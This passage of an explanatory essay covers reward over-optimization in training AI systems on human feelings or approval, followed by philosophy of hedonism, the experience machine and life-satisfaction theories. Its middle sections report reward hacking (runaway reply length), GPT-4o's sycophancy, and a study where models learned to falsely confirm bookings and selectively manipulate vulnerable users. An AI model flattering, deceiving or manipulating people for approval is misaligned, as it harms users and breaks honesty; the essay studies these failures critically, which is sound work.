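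Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment is much stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root. The pattern also held with noisy labels, a third of which disagreed with the gold model.

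In practice, $K$ should grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A developer who collects twenty times as many labelled faces can therefore justify only a slightly longer search. This work still uses the gold model in place of people, and Aouad and colleagues list human preferences as something to test next.

Their theory also helps explain why the 2022 curve turns down. The ideal reward model in their proof gives an average score to any answer the comparisons don't cover. Searching for high scores therefore doesn't favor these answers, and the true reward levels off without falling. Trained networks, however, can give very high scores to inputs unlike anything in their training data.

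### The argument from generated faces

Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher, used generated faces to argue for optimism in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Nobody could write down everything that makes a face look right, yet networks trained on photographs generate faces that people take for real. Grace argued that if a network can learn such a complicated concept without missing anything important, it might learn human values that well too.

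Critics replied that these networks generate typical faces, like those in their training data, and do not search for the image that a face recognizer scores highest. That image may not look like a face at all. Gao and colleagues point to a large literature showing that all kinds of neural networks have adversarial examples, which are inputs adjusted until a network misclassifies them.

On the curve, drawing one face from a generator is the case $d = 0$. So realistic faces are good evidence that a network's concept is accurate in the middle of its range, which is more than many people expected in 2008, but they are no evidence about the extremes. Hibbard's machine was supposed to maximize the learned score. A machine that instead imitated the happy lives in its training data would be unlikely to build molecular smileys, but it would also be unlikely to make anyone's life much better than those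 lives, which was the purpose of Hibbard's machine.

A machine could also search in a limited way, such as by choosing the best of ten typical plans. This gives some of the benefit of a search while keeping to plans that people would recognize. Grace's argument works better for such a machine than for one that searches without limit.

### A simulated user's feelings as the reward

Several groups have now trained language models on something close to Hibbard's reward, though mostly with simulated people. In *RLVER*, a project at the Chinese technology company Tencent, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make a *simulated user* feel better. The simulated user is a second language model that plays a person in conversation and reports that person's feelings. Each simulated user has a personality, a troubling situation and a hidden wish, such as wanting to be listened to. After each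 of the model's replies, the simulated user works out how the person would feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

Training started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with no special training in emotional support. Its average score on a benchmark of supportive conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2 in the best version, which wrote out its thoughts before each reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 82.4. The share of conversations that ended below 10 points fell from 76% to 9%. On everyday chat, which was not part of the training, the average rose from 37.8 to 62.1. The model lost little of its ability in mathematics and following instructions, and became slightly better at programming.

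These results show that reinforcement learning can raise this kind of score a great deal, but not that the model makes people feel better, because by default the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the user in both training and testing. DeepSeek-V3 also sorted the replies into types for the analysis of how the trained model's behaviour had changed. The benchmark score corresponds to the proxy score in the 2022 experiments, and there is no gold score to compare it with. The main results include no ratings by people who talked to the trained model.

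Wang and colleagues defend the score by citing its strong correlation with an established questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy, but that evidence comes from earlier work on the simulator, before they used it as a reward. Such a correlation can disappear once models are trained on the score, just as length stops being a sign of a better answer once a system is trained to write longer ones.

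They also checked for a familiar exploit, longer replies, and found that length alone did not explain the higher scores. During training, praise and expressions of deep empathy became much more common, while advice and analysis of the user's problem stayed rare. Wang and colleagues describe this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, but the scores are equally consistent with a move towards whatever this simulator rates highly.

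The hidden wishes make that worry more concrete. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the other person to agree. In another 57, the user wants sincere praise for something they did. In these scenarios, the reward depends on giving users the verdict they want, whether or not it is fair. But in 132 others, the user wants help with self-reflection or a critical look at what went wrong, and a model that only flattered should do badly in those.

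Testing with a stricter simulator gives some idea of how much the score depends on the simulated user. The ordinary simulated user often responds well to general encouragement, even when the reply misses what the user wanted. The stricter one says less about its feelings, and its mood improves only when a reply addresses what it wants. The best model's score fell from 79.2 with the ordinary simulator to 59.6 with the stricter one. Some of the drop must come from the stricter users being harder to read, and the rest may be gains that depended on easily pleased users. Training with the stricter simulator did not solve the problem, as the resulting model scored only 44.7 on it. Wang and colleagues suspect that users who rarely respond well give a weak model too little to learn from.

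One way to keep an emotional reward honest is to combine it with a result that doesn't depend on feelings. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained systems that help users complete practical tasks. They rewarded the system for completing the task and also for the simulated user's next emotion, which counts as +1 if positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. The system tries several replies at the same point in a conversation, and each reply's emotional reward is

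$$\frac{m - \bar m}{\mathrm{SD}(m)},$$

where $m$ is the value of the emotion that follows it and $\bar m$ is the average over all the replies. If four replies lead to +1, 0, 0 and −1, their rewards are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If all four please the user, the researchers discard them, and the system learns nothing from that moment.

This rule removes any emotional incentive to turn a satisfied user into an ecstatic one, which is useful in a reward that a system might otherwise push to extremes. Feng and colleagues tested the result with people as well as simulations. Adding emotion improved task success and users' ratings of the experience overall, but had a mixed effect on the accuracy of what the system told them. This result is more modest than the jump to 79.2, but it is better evidence about people.

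### Accurate reward models that failed in training

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) at the company NatureSelect trained an AI companion on empathy and compared two kinds of reward model for it. A *scalar* reward model reads a reply and outputs a number, while a *generative* one first writes out its reasoning about what this user needs and then decides whether the reply is better than a reference answer. They also trained two models to judge whether a reply sounds human, one given only the reply and the other also given the conversation before it.

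| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out cases | What happened when a system trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, scalar | 98.0% | Replies quickly grew to the maximum length |
| Empathy, generative | 93.3% | The reward rose steadily |
| Sounds human, reply only | 90.8% | Replies sounded natural but ignored logic |
| Sounds human, with context | 89.5% | Usable |

In both pairs, the more accurate model was the one that failed. The comparison for empathy is a little unfair to the generative model, which had to give the right verdict twice, once with the answers in each order. The reply-only judge of human speech scored 90.6% on a set of deliberately difficult cases, against 31.3% for the other model in its pair. A developer who chose reward models by their test scores would have picked the wrong one each time.

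The scalar model failed because of its training data. Zhang and colleagues had kept only the best answers as examples of good replies, and these were usually longer than the bad ones. Length predicted quality fairly well on the test set, which had the same bias. But a system in training can write replies of any length, and this one soon learned that writing more was the easiest way to increase its reward. An earlier attempt to use a general-purpose language model as the judge of human speech failed similarly: the reward rose while the replies became increasingly strange.

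It isn't clear how much of the generative model's success comes from its written reasoning, because the model also compared each reply with a reference answer and gave a yes or no. When Zhang and colleagues used reference answers with the scalar model, the runaway growth began after about 4,000 training samples instead of 3,000. Yes-or-no rewards also delayed it. The scalar model still failed with these changes, so the reasoning or some other difference probably matters too.

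Reward also rises steadily when over-optimization goes undetected, so the final system needs an independent test. Zhang and colleagues criticize the simulator behind *RLVER* for using one model both to converse and to score the conversation. Their simulator separates the two roles, and the model playing the user isn't shown the grading criteria. In this test, their companion succeeded in 14 of 30 difficult conversations, while the model they started from succeeded in none. But the main judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written the reference answers for training, so the companion may have partly learned what Gemini rates as empathetic.

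### Training on users' approval

In April 2025, OpenAI ran into a version of this problem with real users. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it so agreeable that the company began withdrawing the update after three days. The new version flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

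Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to say what people want to hear, and released the update anyway. The user trial could not have shown whether the testers were right, because it measured the same approval that the training had increased. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much damage the ratings alone would have done.

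A controlled experiment isolates the effect better. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on simulated users' ratings in settings such as therapy-like conversations and booking help. The models learned to manipulate and deceive. Some told users that a booking had gone through when it had failed, and others encouraged harmful habits.

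Most worryingly, even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. An inspector who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Mixing in safety training, or using another language model to filter the training data, helped in some cases but made the manipulation subtler in others. The users were simulated, so the experiment is limited evidence about real people, but the GPT-4o update makes the general finding easy to believe.

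Approval is a different signal from happiness, and Hibbard's machine might also watch what happened to people afterwards. A person whose booking doesn't exist will eventually be unhappy, so a machine that also counted later reactions would have less reason to lie about bookings. It would still have a reason to tell lies that nobody discovers, and training on long-term reactions also rewards a system for changing what people want.

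### Limits, ensembles and fresh labels

The most direct remedy is to stop before the peak. Developers usually do this with a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the system moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like ending the training early. At any given distance from the starting point, the true reward was no higher with the penalty than without it, though they cautioned that this could depend on their setup.

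A limit helps only if its designer knows roughly where the peak is. In the example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a designer who believed that $\beta$ was 0.1 would aim for $d = 5$, where the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had a gold model, but nobody has one for happiness.

Distance is also an imperfect measure of danger. Gao and colleagues note that a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. If a chatbot changes drastically with 2% of its users, by a KL divergence of 5, and not at all with the others, its average divergence is only 0.1, so a limit on the average would do little to prevent this.

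Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust a plan only if all of them score it highly, for instance by using the lowest score. Armstrong's cautious machine applies the same idea to different meanings of a label, evaluating a plan mainly by the meaning under which it does worst. If each of three models overrates one situation in 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, all three overrate only one situation in a billion. But models trained on the same labels share some of their errors. If a tenth of each model's errors are common to all three, they all overrate one situation in 10,000, and a search through 10,000 situations has a 63% chance of meeting at least one such situation.

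Aouad and colleagues cite several experiments in which ensembles or deliberately pessimistic scores reduced over-optimization. In one of them, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles of reward models reduce *reward hacking* (earning reward in ways the designers did not intend) but do not eliminate it. An ensemble does not correct mistakes that the raters share, such as taking a salesperson's smile for happiness.

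Developers can also collect new labels as the system changes. People judge its latest outputs, a new reward model learns from their verdicts, and training continues. This deals directly with distribution shift, because the reward model now learns from the cases that the search has found. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning on the assumption that the coefficients stay the same in each round and that distances add up. Splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds then adds

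$$\beta d \log k$$

to the true reward. With $\beta = 0.2$ and $d = 5$, the second round adds 0.69 and the tenth only 0.11. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise reports that retraining on new feedback slows over-optimization, with smaller gains each time.

New labels come closest of these remedies to fixing the cause, and Hibbard's 2004 design, with its continually corrected definition of happiness, was an early step toward this approach. New labels work when people can recognize a failure when they see it. Raters will mark down an answer that rambles on for pages, but they may rate a flattering answer higher than before, as users did in OpenAI's trial, and each new round of labels then strengthens the flaw. The method also requires that people can still correct the system after it has found a harmful plan, and Yudkowsky doubted that they could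 do so with a powerful machine.

### Whether good behaviour generalizes

Researchers can also reward how a system behaves, regardless of how the user feels about it. In the OpenAI study *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction, fairness and concern for human welfare. They wrote realistic conversations in which pressure or uncertainty makes these traits hard to maintain, and mixed a small amount of them into otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning. A comparison model received the same amount of training without these conversations.

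The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception, reward hacking, health advice and mental health. Training on health conversations alone also improved a model's results on unrelated tests of deception and reward hacking. Earlier work had found that training on bad medical advice can make a model behave badly in general, and this result suggests that good behaviour can spread in the same way.

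The improvements also held up against attempts to undo them. Instructions to play a harmful character did less damage to the model with trait training, while instructions to be more helpful worked equally well on both models. After further training on bad medical advice, the model with trait training kept much more of its good behaviour outside medicine than the comparison model did. But that comparison model had received no reinforcement learning at all, so some of the resistance could come from reinforcement learning in general, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge.

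The result matters for a happiness reward because the flattery in GPT-4o and the lies in the booking experiment are failures of honesty. A system that had learned to be honest in many situations might avoid some of the easy ways to please people. But this is a company's study of its own models, and the number of improved evaluations doesn't show how large the improvements were. Trait scores are also proxies, and a small amount of trait data in a larger mixture puts only weak pressure on the model to raise them. The study is evidence that good behaviour can spread to new subjects, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a system were optimized as hard for honesty scores as the *Echo-N1* system was for empathy scores.

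## Happiness as the whole of a good life

Suppose a machine had learned exactly what human happiness is, and no search for high scores could fool it. It would give a high score to someone kept happy by Yudkowsky's imaginary drug euphoride, but many of us would not want that life for ourselves or our children. Hedonists, who think only pleasure and the absence of suffering are good for a person, think we would be wrong to refuse it for our own sake.

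Hedonism in this sense is a claim about what is good for a person. It does not imply that people always pursue their own pleasure, a separate claim called *psychological hedonism*, or that they ought to. A hedonist can admire a doctor who gives up a comfortable life to work in a war zone and still think the choice makes the doctor's life worse.

### What hedonists count

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the simplest version in 1789. A pleasure is worth more the more intense it is and the longer it lasts. If $a(t)$ is how good a person feels at time $t$, with suffering counted as negative, a life of length $T$ is worth

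$$W = \int_0^T a(t)\,dt.$$

This is the same kind of sum that favours the short trial in the cold-water experiment. The source of the pleasure doesn't affect the total, so a children's game is as good as poetry if it is equally pleasant.

The contemporary philosopher Roger Crisp uses a story to show an odd consequence of Bentham's sum. A soul waiting to be born can choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster, which feels only a faint, steady pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. If Haydn's 77 years average 6 on some scale of pleasure and the oyster's life averages 0.01, then by that sum the oyster has the better life once it has lived more than 46,200 years.

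John Stuart Mill tried to avoid such results by ranking pleasures by quality as well as quantity. He thought that people who know the pleasures of both mind and body would not give up those of the mind for any amount of bodily pleasure, so no number of years could make the oyster's life the better one. Critics ask why these people choose as they do. If poetry is just more pleasant than a warm bath, Mill has added nothing to Bentham. But if it is better without being more pleasant, something other than pleasure makes it better, and Mill is no longer a hedonist. His defenders answer that pleasantness comes in different kinds, which can't be measured on a single scale.

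The American philosopher Fred Feldman holds that the pleasure that counts is an attitude rather than a sensation. He calls this attitude, being pleased about something, *attitudinal pleasure*. A runner whose legs ache can be pleased that she has finished a marathon. Sunbathing and solving a crossword feel nothing alike, but both are pleasures because people are pleased to be doing them. Feldman also described a version of hedonism in which pleasure counts for more when it is about something true. If false pleasures counted a tenth as much as true ones, a man whose pleasure in his business partner's honesty was 8 out of 10 would gain only 0.8 from it while the partner was stealing from him. But two lives that feel exactly the same could then differ in value, which hedonists usually deny.

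Daniel Haybron, another American philosopher, identifies happiness with a person's emotional condition as a whole, including deep moods and emotions and how readily the person falls into them. Eating a biscuit is pleasant but makes hardly anyone happier. An anxious man may laugh all through a film and still be unhappy, because his dread is ready to return afterwards. This *emotional-state theory* describes a person's psychology and leaves open how much that state is worth. Two people can agree that the patient on euphoride is happy in Haybron's sense and disagree about whether his life is going well. To settle that, they need a theory of wellbeing. In Haybron's own, happiness is a large part of wellbeing but not all of it.

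### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974 and revised in 1989. He imagined a machine that can give people any experience they like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves them back, in a way that feels exactly like the real thing. In the first version, people come out every two years to choose new experiences. In the second, they enter for life and forget that they have done so. They need not stay outside to help others, because friendly beings from another galaxy have offered the machine to everyone. Nozick asked readers whether they would plug in.

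Nozick expected most people to refuse. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which can be set out in steps:

1. If only experiences matter to how well a life goes, then almost anyone with an ordinary life would be better off in the machine.
2. When people consider only their own good, the great majority prefer reality.
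3. The best explanation is that they value contact with reality for its own sake.
4. The best explanation for so many reasonable people valuing it for its own sake is that it really is good for them.
5. So experiences are not all that matters, and hedonism is false.

Because of steps 3 and 4, the argument is not a proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that most people also value wealth, but it doesn't follow that anyone who doesn't value wealth is mistaken. Hedonists have attacked every step between the first and the last.

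| Reply | What it denies |
|---|---|
| People worry that the machine will break or that their families will suffer | Step 2, because these people are not answering the question in the story |
| People cling to whatever life they already have | Step 3 |
| People want reality because it has usually made them happy | Step 3 or step 4, depending on the version |
| What people want is a poor guide to what is good for them | Step 4 |

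Baber (2008) makes the last of these replies in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, arguing that you can infer what is good for people from what they would choose only if you already believe that getting what you want makes a life go well. The thought experiment therefore can't test that belief or its rivals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), by contrast, counts the machine as a reason to prefer desire theories, or theories with several basic goods, to hedonism. Baber's objection seems too strong, because a preference can be a sign that something is good for a person without being what makes it good.

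### How people answer

Philosophers long took the second step for granted. Weijers, who later tested that step, found 28 scholars who had written that the experience machine refutes hedonism. Experiments since 2010 have varied one part of the scenario at a time.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the story by telling 72 American students to imagine that they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. He told some of them nothing about their real lives. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he told others either that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison or that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

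In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) tried to remove the distractions. His participants advised a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. He spent the other half in reality. Participants had to ignore the effects on other people and assume that the machine always works. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) kept Boris but made his two possible lives equally happy. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared a short version of the original story with one about a pill.

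| Story | Study | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine | Weijers, 79 people | 84% |
| Nozick's machine, shortened | Hindriks and Douven | 71% |
| Already inside, real life unknown | De Brigard | 54% |
| Already inside, real life in prison | De Brigard | 13% |
| Already inside, real life in Monaco | De Brigard | 50% |
| Boris, machine far more enjoyable | Weijers, 82 people | 45.5% |
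| Boris, both lives equally happy | Rowland, 81 people | 90% |

Disbelief in the machine explains some of the refusals. Weijers judged that 34% of those who refused Nozick's offer had ignored the rules of the story, for example by worrying about a breakdown, and that another 10% had added frightening details. But if we discard all of those refusals and keep everyone who plugged in, about 75% of the remaining people still refuse. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to do much to prevent such lapses of imagination. In a 2018 study by the philosopher Guido Löhr, they affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople.

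De Brigard's explanation is *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for the way things already are. People in reality want to stay there, and people who imagine being in a machine often want to stay there too. The 13% figure, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as his result, comes only from the prison story, where staying is the better choice on almost any theory. The Monaco story is much better evidence for the bias, because leaving would give the students reality and presumably more pleasure, yet half of them stayed. But they may also have been thinking of the friends they would lose, which is not irrational. The samples are also small. If De Brigard divided the students equally, each percentage is based on 24 people and could easily be off by 20 points.

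His reversed story also has the opposite fault from Nozick's, because status quo bias now favours the machine. In Boris's case, neither option is the status quo, and people split almost evenly. With 82 participants, 45.5% is not statistically distinguishable from half. Weijers concluded that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter. Still, hedonism clearly favours the machine, which offers Boris a vastly more enjoyable life, and nearly half the participants rejected that answer.

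Rowland thinks many people believe that reality is good for us but that a large gain in pleasure can outweigh it. That would explain why more people choose reality for Boris when it doesn't make him less happy. It would also explain why far more of De Brigard's students preferred the machine when the alternative was a real life in prison than when it was a real life in Monaco.

The 90% in Rowland's own experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Even someone who is nearly sure that hedonism is true, but thinks there is a 5% chance that reality matters, should choose reality if they lose no happiness by doing so. Critics call this the *freebie problem*. Participants also couldn't answer that the lives were equally good. Rowland replies that he asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. This suggests that few of them were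 convinced hedonists, but it doesn't show how much happiness the others would give up for reality.

Moral feelings may also affect the answers. The utilitarian philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think we prefer the real life partly because it contributes something to the world, which makes it morally better but not better for the person living it. Some of this influence may remain even when people are told to ignore the effects on others.

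In Hindriks and Douven's study, 53% of people said they would take a pill that gives pleasant experiences without a simulated world, while 29% said they would enter the experience machine. Perhaps people mind false experiences more than unearned pleasure. But a pill is also more familiar than a tank with electrodes, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

Arrieta and Bolte (2023), in *Red or Blue Pill?*, registered a plan for a more realistic experiment that doesn't involve the machine. Participants choose for a man named Alex, who wants two economics books with handwritten notes from their authors. He can get either the originals or copies with fake notes that nobody can tell from the real ones. Participants decide how much of Alex's bonus, up to 50 dollars, they would give up for the originals, both when he will learn which books he has and when he won't. Anyone who thinks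 that only experiences matter should give up nothing when Alex won't find out.

In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino reports on choices that participants made for other people. Of the participants, 42% treated a person's welfare as independent of what that person believed, 22% treated it as depending only on those beliefs, and 29% cared about both beliefs and reality. So about seven in ten gave reality some weight in a setting without an experience machine. Some of them may simply have thought it wrong to give someone a fake, which is again a moral objection.

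### Where the wish for reality comes from

Even if most people do value reality for its own sake, hedonists can try to explain why. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires. People who keep track of the real world usually fare better than people who lose themselves in fantasies, so we learn to want contact with reality, and we keep that desire even when we imagine a machine in which it would no longer benefit us. Crisp, himself a hedonist, describes a related pattern, often called the paradox of hedonism. People who care about their work and friends for their own sake tend to enjoy life more than people who treat them as a means to pleasure. A hedonist should therefore expect happy people to care about things other than happiness.

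In its boldest form, Silverstein's explanation is that people who refuse the machine are still seeking pleasure, which would undermine step 3. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this assumes psychological hedonism, and that the refusals are evidence against it because people appear to turn down the more pleasant life. Silverstein would have to suppose that an unconscious desire for pleasure drives their conscious choice. A milder version is more plausible. Plugging in would be frightening, and people often give up a lasting benefit to avoid a brief fright, as when they put off going to the dentist.

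One can also accept step 3 and use the explanation to argue against step 4. On this reading, people do value reality for its own sake, but they would do so whether or not it was good for them, because the desire grew out of what brought them pleasure. This is a serious objection to trusting the intuition, but it applies to pleasure as well. Evolution probably made us want pleasure because pleasant things, such as food and company, helped our ancestors survive and have children. If we should doubt the value of reality because our desire for it grew out of something else, it is hard to see why we shouldn't also doubt the value of pleasure. Hedonists can answer that we know pleasure is good from feeling it, not from desiring it, but that is a separate argument, and it doesn't show that nothing else is good.

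### What people give up happiness for

Researchers can also test psychological hedonism with everyday decisions instead of a strange machine. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave 2,699 people pairs of options. One pair compared a job paying $80,000 a year that leaves time for 7.5 hours of sleep with a job paying $140,000 that leaves time for 6. Most participants said which option they would choose and also which would make them happier. The participants were patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative group of American adults, and students at Cornell University.

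The two answers agreed 83% of the time, and when they differed, it was mostly in the same direction. Among the students who compared the two jobs, 23% expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the money, and only 1% did the reverse. When the choice was between following an interest and a more practical career, 35% expected the interest to make them happier but chose the career. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, the answers differed only 5% of the time, which suggests that the mismatches in the other choices were not just due to carelessness.

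The researchers also asked the students how each option would affect eleven other parts of life, and estimated how much each part contributed to their choices. A one-point increase in happiness, on a seven-point scale, moved a choice by 0.46 points on a six-point scale. The same increase in purpose moved it by 0.12, in control over one's life and family happiness by 0.08 each, and in social status by 0.06. It would therefore take nearly four points of purpose to make up for one point of happiness. Happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in choices, and adding all the other parts raised this only to 41%.

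Happiness is therefore by far the best single predictor of what these students would choose, but they also choose for other reasons. Asking the same people what they would choose and what would make them happier may have exaggerated the difference between the two answers. In comparable scenarios, the share choosing an option differed from the share expecting it to make them happier by an average of 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and 7.4 when different people did. The choices were also hypothetical.

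These results count against the bold form of Silverstein's explanation, since people knowingly chose what they expected to make them less happy. They are weaker evidence against hedonism about wellbeing, because a student who takes the practical career may be making a mistake, or a sacrifice for her parents. Some psychologists think people give too little weight to feelings when making decisions, because pay and other numbers seem like more rational reasons. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the opposite possibility, that the choices are sound and researchers have misunderstood what people want.

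The act of choosing also brings feelings. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) argue that guilt, pride and anxiety about a decision make choices an unreliable measure of welfare. They correct for this by combining choices with reports of wellbeing. A student might choose the career to escape the guilt of disappointing her family. If she left that guilt out when she predicted her happiness, her choice could be motivated by her own happiness more than it appears.

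### Pills, science and a world of bliss

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* opens with a prediction by the futurist Greg Stock that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him that he would not take them. Stock answered that they would be far more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take one. He wanted to discover things as well as to enjoy discovering them. He accepted that happiness is valuable but denied that every other value reduces to it.

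Nobody in this conversation disputes how the pill would feel, so the example avoids the worry that people refuse because they doubt the technology. But it has the other weaknesses of Nozick's story. Science benefits other people, so Yudkowsky might be right to refuse the pill even if taking it would be better for him. A hedonist can also say that Yudkowsky's predictions about himself are not evidence about what would make his life go best.

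A utilitarian who accepts hedonism might agree that she should refuse to plug in for now, because by staying outside the machine she may persuade two other people to plug in, and two blissful lives add more happiness than one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that such a utilitarian would plug in only if every other sentient being were already inside and she owed nothing to future generations. In that world, if the machines never failed, nobody would be neglecting a child or leaving a disease uncured. The utilitarian can then argue that our distrust of bliss made sense when a blissful person would have forgotten to eat, but that we should accept bliss once it is safe.

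Few people find a future of pure pleasure attractive. In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, the philosopher Kelly Inglis described a world in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces constant, pure pleasure, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% of participants thought it a good future that we should want to achieve. Some may have imagined that it would be disgusting, or that it would be boring, which the description rules out. The question was also about everyone's future, so it invited moral judgements as well as judgements about what is good for a person. The result does not refute the utilitarian, who expected people to dislike the idea.

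Someone unsure about hedonism still has to decide how much to risk on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a life of secure bliss is worth 100 if hedonism is true and 20 if contact with reality also matters, while a happy life in the real world is worth 60 or 70 respectively. If $p$ is the probability that hedonism is true, bliss is the better bet when

$$100p + 20(1-p) > 60p + 70(1-p),$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 56%. The threshold moves with the numbers, and someone who thought a life in the machine nearly worthless would need to be much more confident. It should also be higher if the choice is permanent. People outside could change their minds and plug in later, but people inside would have forgotten that there was anything to reconsider.

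## Satisfaction as the target

Someone who turns down a life of bliss may still want a life they can be satisfied with, but "satisfied" can mean several things. Suppose Ruth has spent years writing a novel. A chatbot tells her it is brilliant, and she gives the answer a thumbs-up. She thinks of herself as a successful writer, but the novel is bad. Ruth is satisfied with the answer and, looking back, with her life, but her desire to write a good novel, one of her strongest, is unsatisfied.

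A machine meant to satisfy people could aim at their contentment with their lives, the fulfilment of their desires, or the ratings they give it. Philosophers have built theories of wellbeing on each of the first two. Ratings are much easier to collect, and developers use them to train chatbots.

### Being content with one's life

On a *life-satisfaction theory* of wellbeing, a life goes well to the extent that the person living it judges that it does. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, illustrates the appeal of this view with a painter who is poor, rejected and miserable, but who firmly believes that life as an accountant would be worse. A hedonist has to say the painter would be better off as a happier accountant. It seems odd to overrule people about their own lives. The philosopher Peter Railton called it "intolerably alienated" to think that something could be good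 for a person who finds nothing in it to care about.

People can be satisfied with their lives because they are misinformed or because others have taught them to expect very little. In *Welfare, happiness, and ethics*, Sumner (1996) therefore counts satisfaction only if it is informed and autonomous. Satisfaction is informed if learning more about the things that matter to the person would not change their judgment of their life, and autonomous if they formed their own standards, free of indoctrination and coercion.

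A man who discovers that his business partner has been secretly stealing from him may decide that his success was a farce, or he may say that his partner cheated him but his life was great anyway. Sumner thought there was no correct reaction and that the man's own informed verdict settles how well his life went. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, objects that Sumner leaves it unclear which informed verdict counts. The man might call his life a farce in the week he finds out and a success ten years later.

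Petersen also describes a stranger who points a gun at your head, counts to ten and walks away. The gun was a toy, so your terror rested on a false belief. If uninformed satisfaction doesn't count in favour of a life, uninformed misery shouldn't count against it. It would follow that those ten seconds did you no harm, which is hard to accept. Sumner could answer that you may still judge the experience terrible once you know the gun was a toy. But then the false belief no longer disqualifies the misery, and it is less clear why a false belief should disqualify the businessman's happiness.

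Plant's main objection is that the theory would let people make their lives perfect just by deciding that they are. He calls this *automaximisation*. Sumner's conditions don't prevent it, because someone can freely choose a standard that rests on a true belief, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Plant has decided to judge his own life to be going as well as possible, as an easy precaution in case the theory is true. A defender might reply that nobody can sincerely change such a judgement at will, any more than they can decide to believe that it is raining. That may be right, but other people can change our sincere judgements, and a machine could too.

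Another problem is that some beings can't judge their lives at all. Plant argues that if wellbeing consists in such judgements, setting fire to a dog does not make its life go worse. Sumner avoids this by holding that for animals and small children, enjoyment and suffering are enough for wellbeing. Plant replies that the wellbeing of one of our distant ancestors must then have consisted in pleasure, and that of its child in satisfaction, although their minds hardly differed.

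### People who have learned to expect little

Sumner added the autonomy condition because of an objection associated with the economist Amartya Sen. People who live in deprivation often lower their hopes to what they can get, and the resulting wishes are called *adaptive preferences*. A beggar with no prospects or a wife under her husband's control may report being satisfied, but it would be perverse to conclude that they need no help. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made the same objection with examples of women in India who had come to see lower pay or a husband's violence as a normal part of a woman's life.

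Sumner answered that we should not take these people's satisfaction at face value, because they never had the chance to form values of their own. He did not claim that their values were mistaken, so he could reject their reports of satisfaction without telling anybody what they ought to want.

The answer works for clear cases of indoctrination, but Sumner did not fully work out what autonomy is, as Petersen notes. Everyone's standards come partly from upbringing. A monk who is content with a bare room and a labourer who is content with a shack may both have learned to want little, and we need some way to tell them apart. If we reject the labourer's report, the theory gives us no other way to work out how her life is going. Nussbaum proposed checking people's lives against a list of things that everyone should be able to do or be, but that gives up the idea that their own satisfaction determines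 how well their lives are going.

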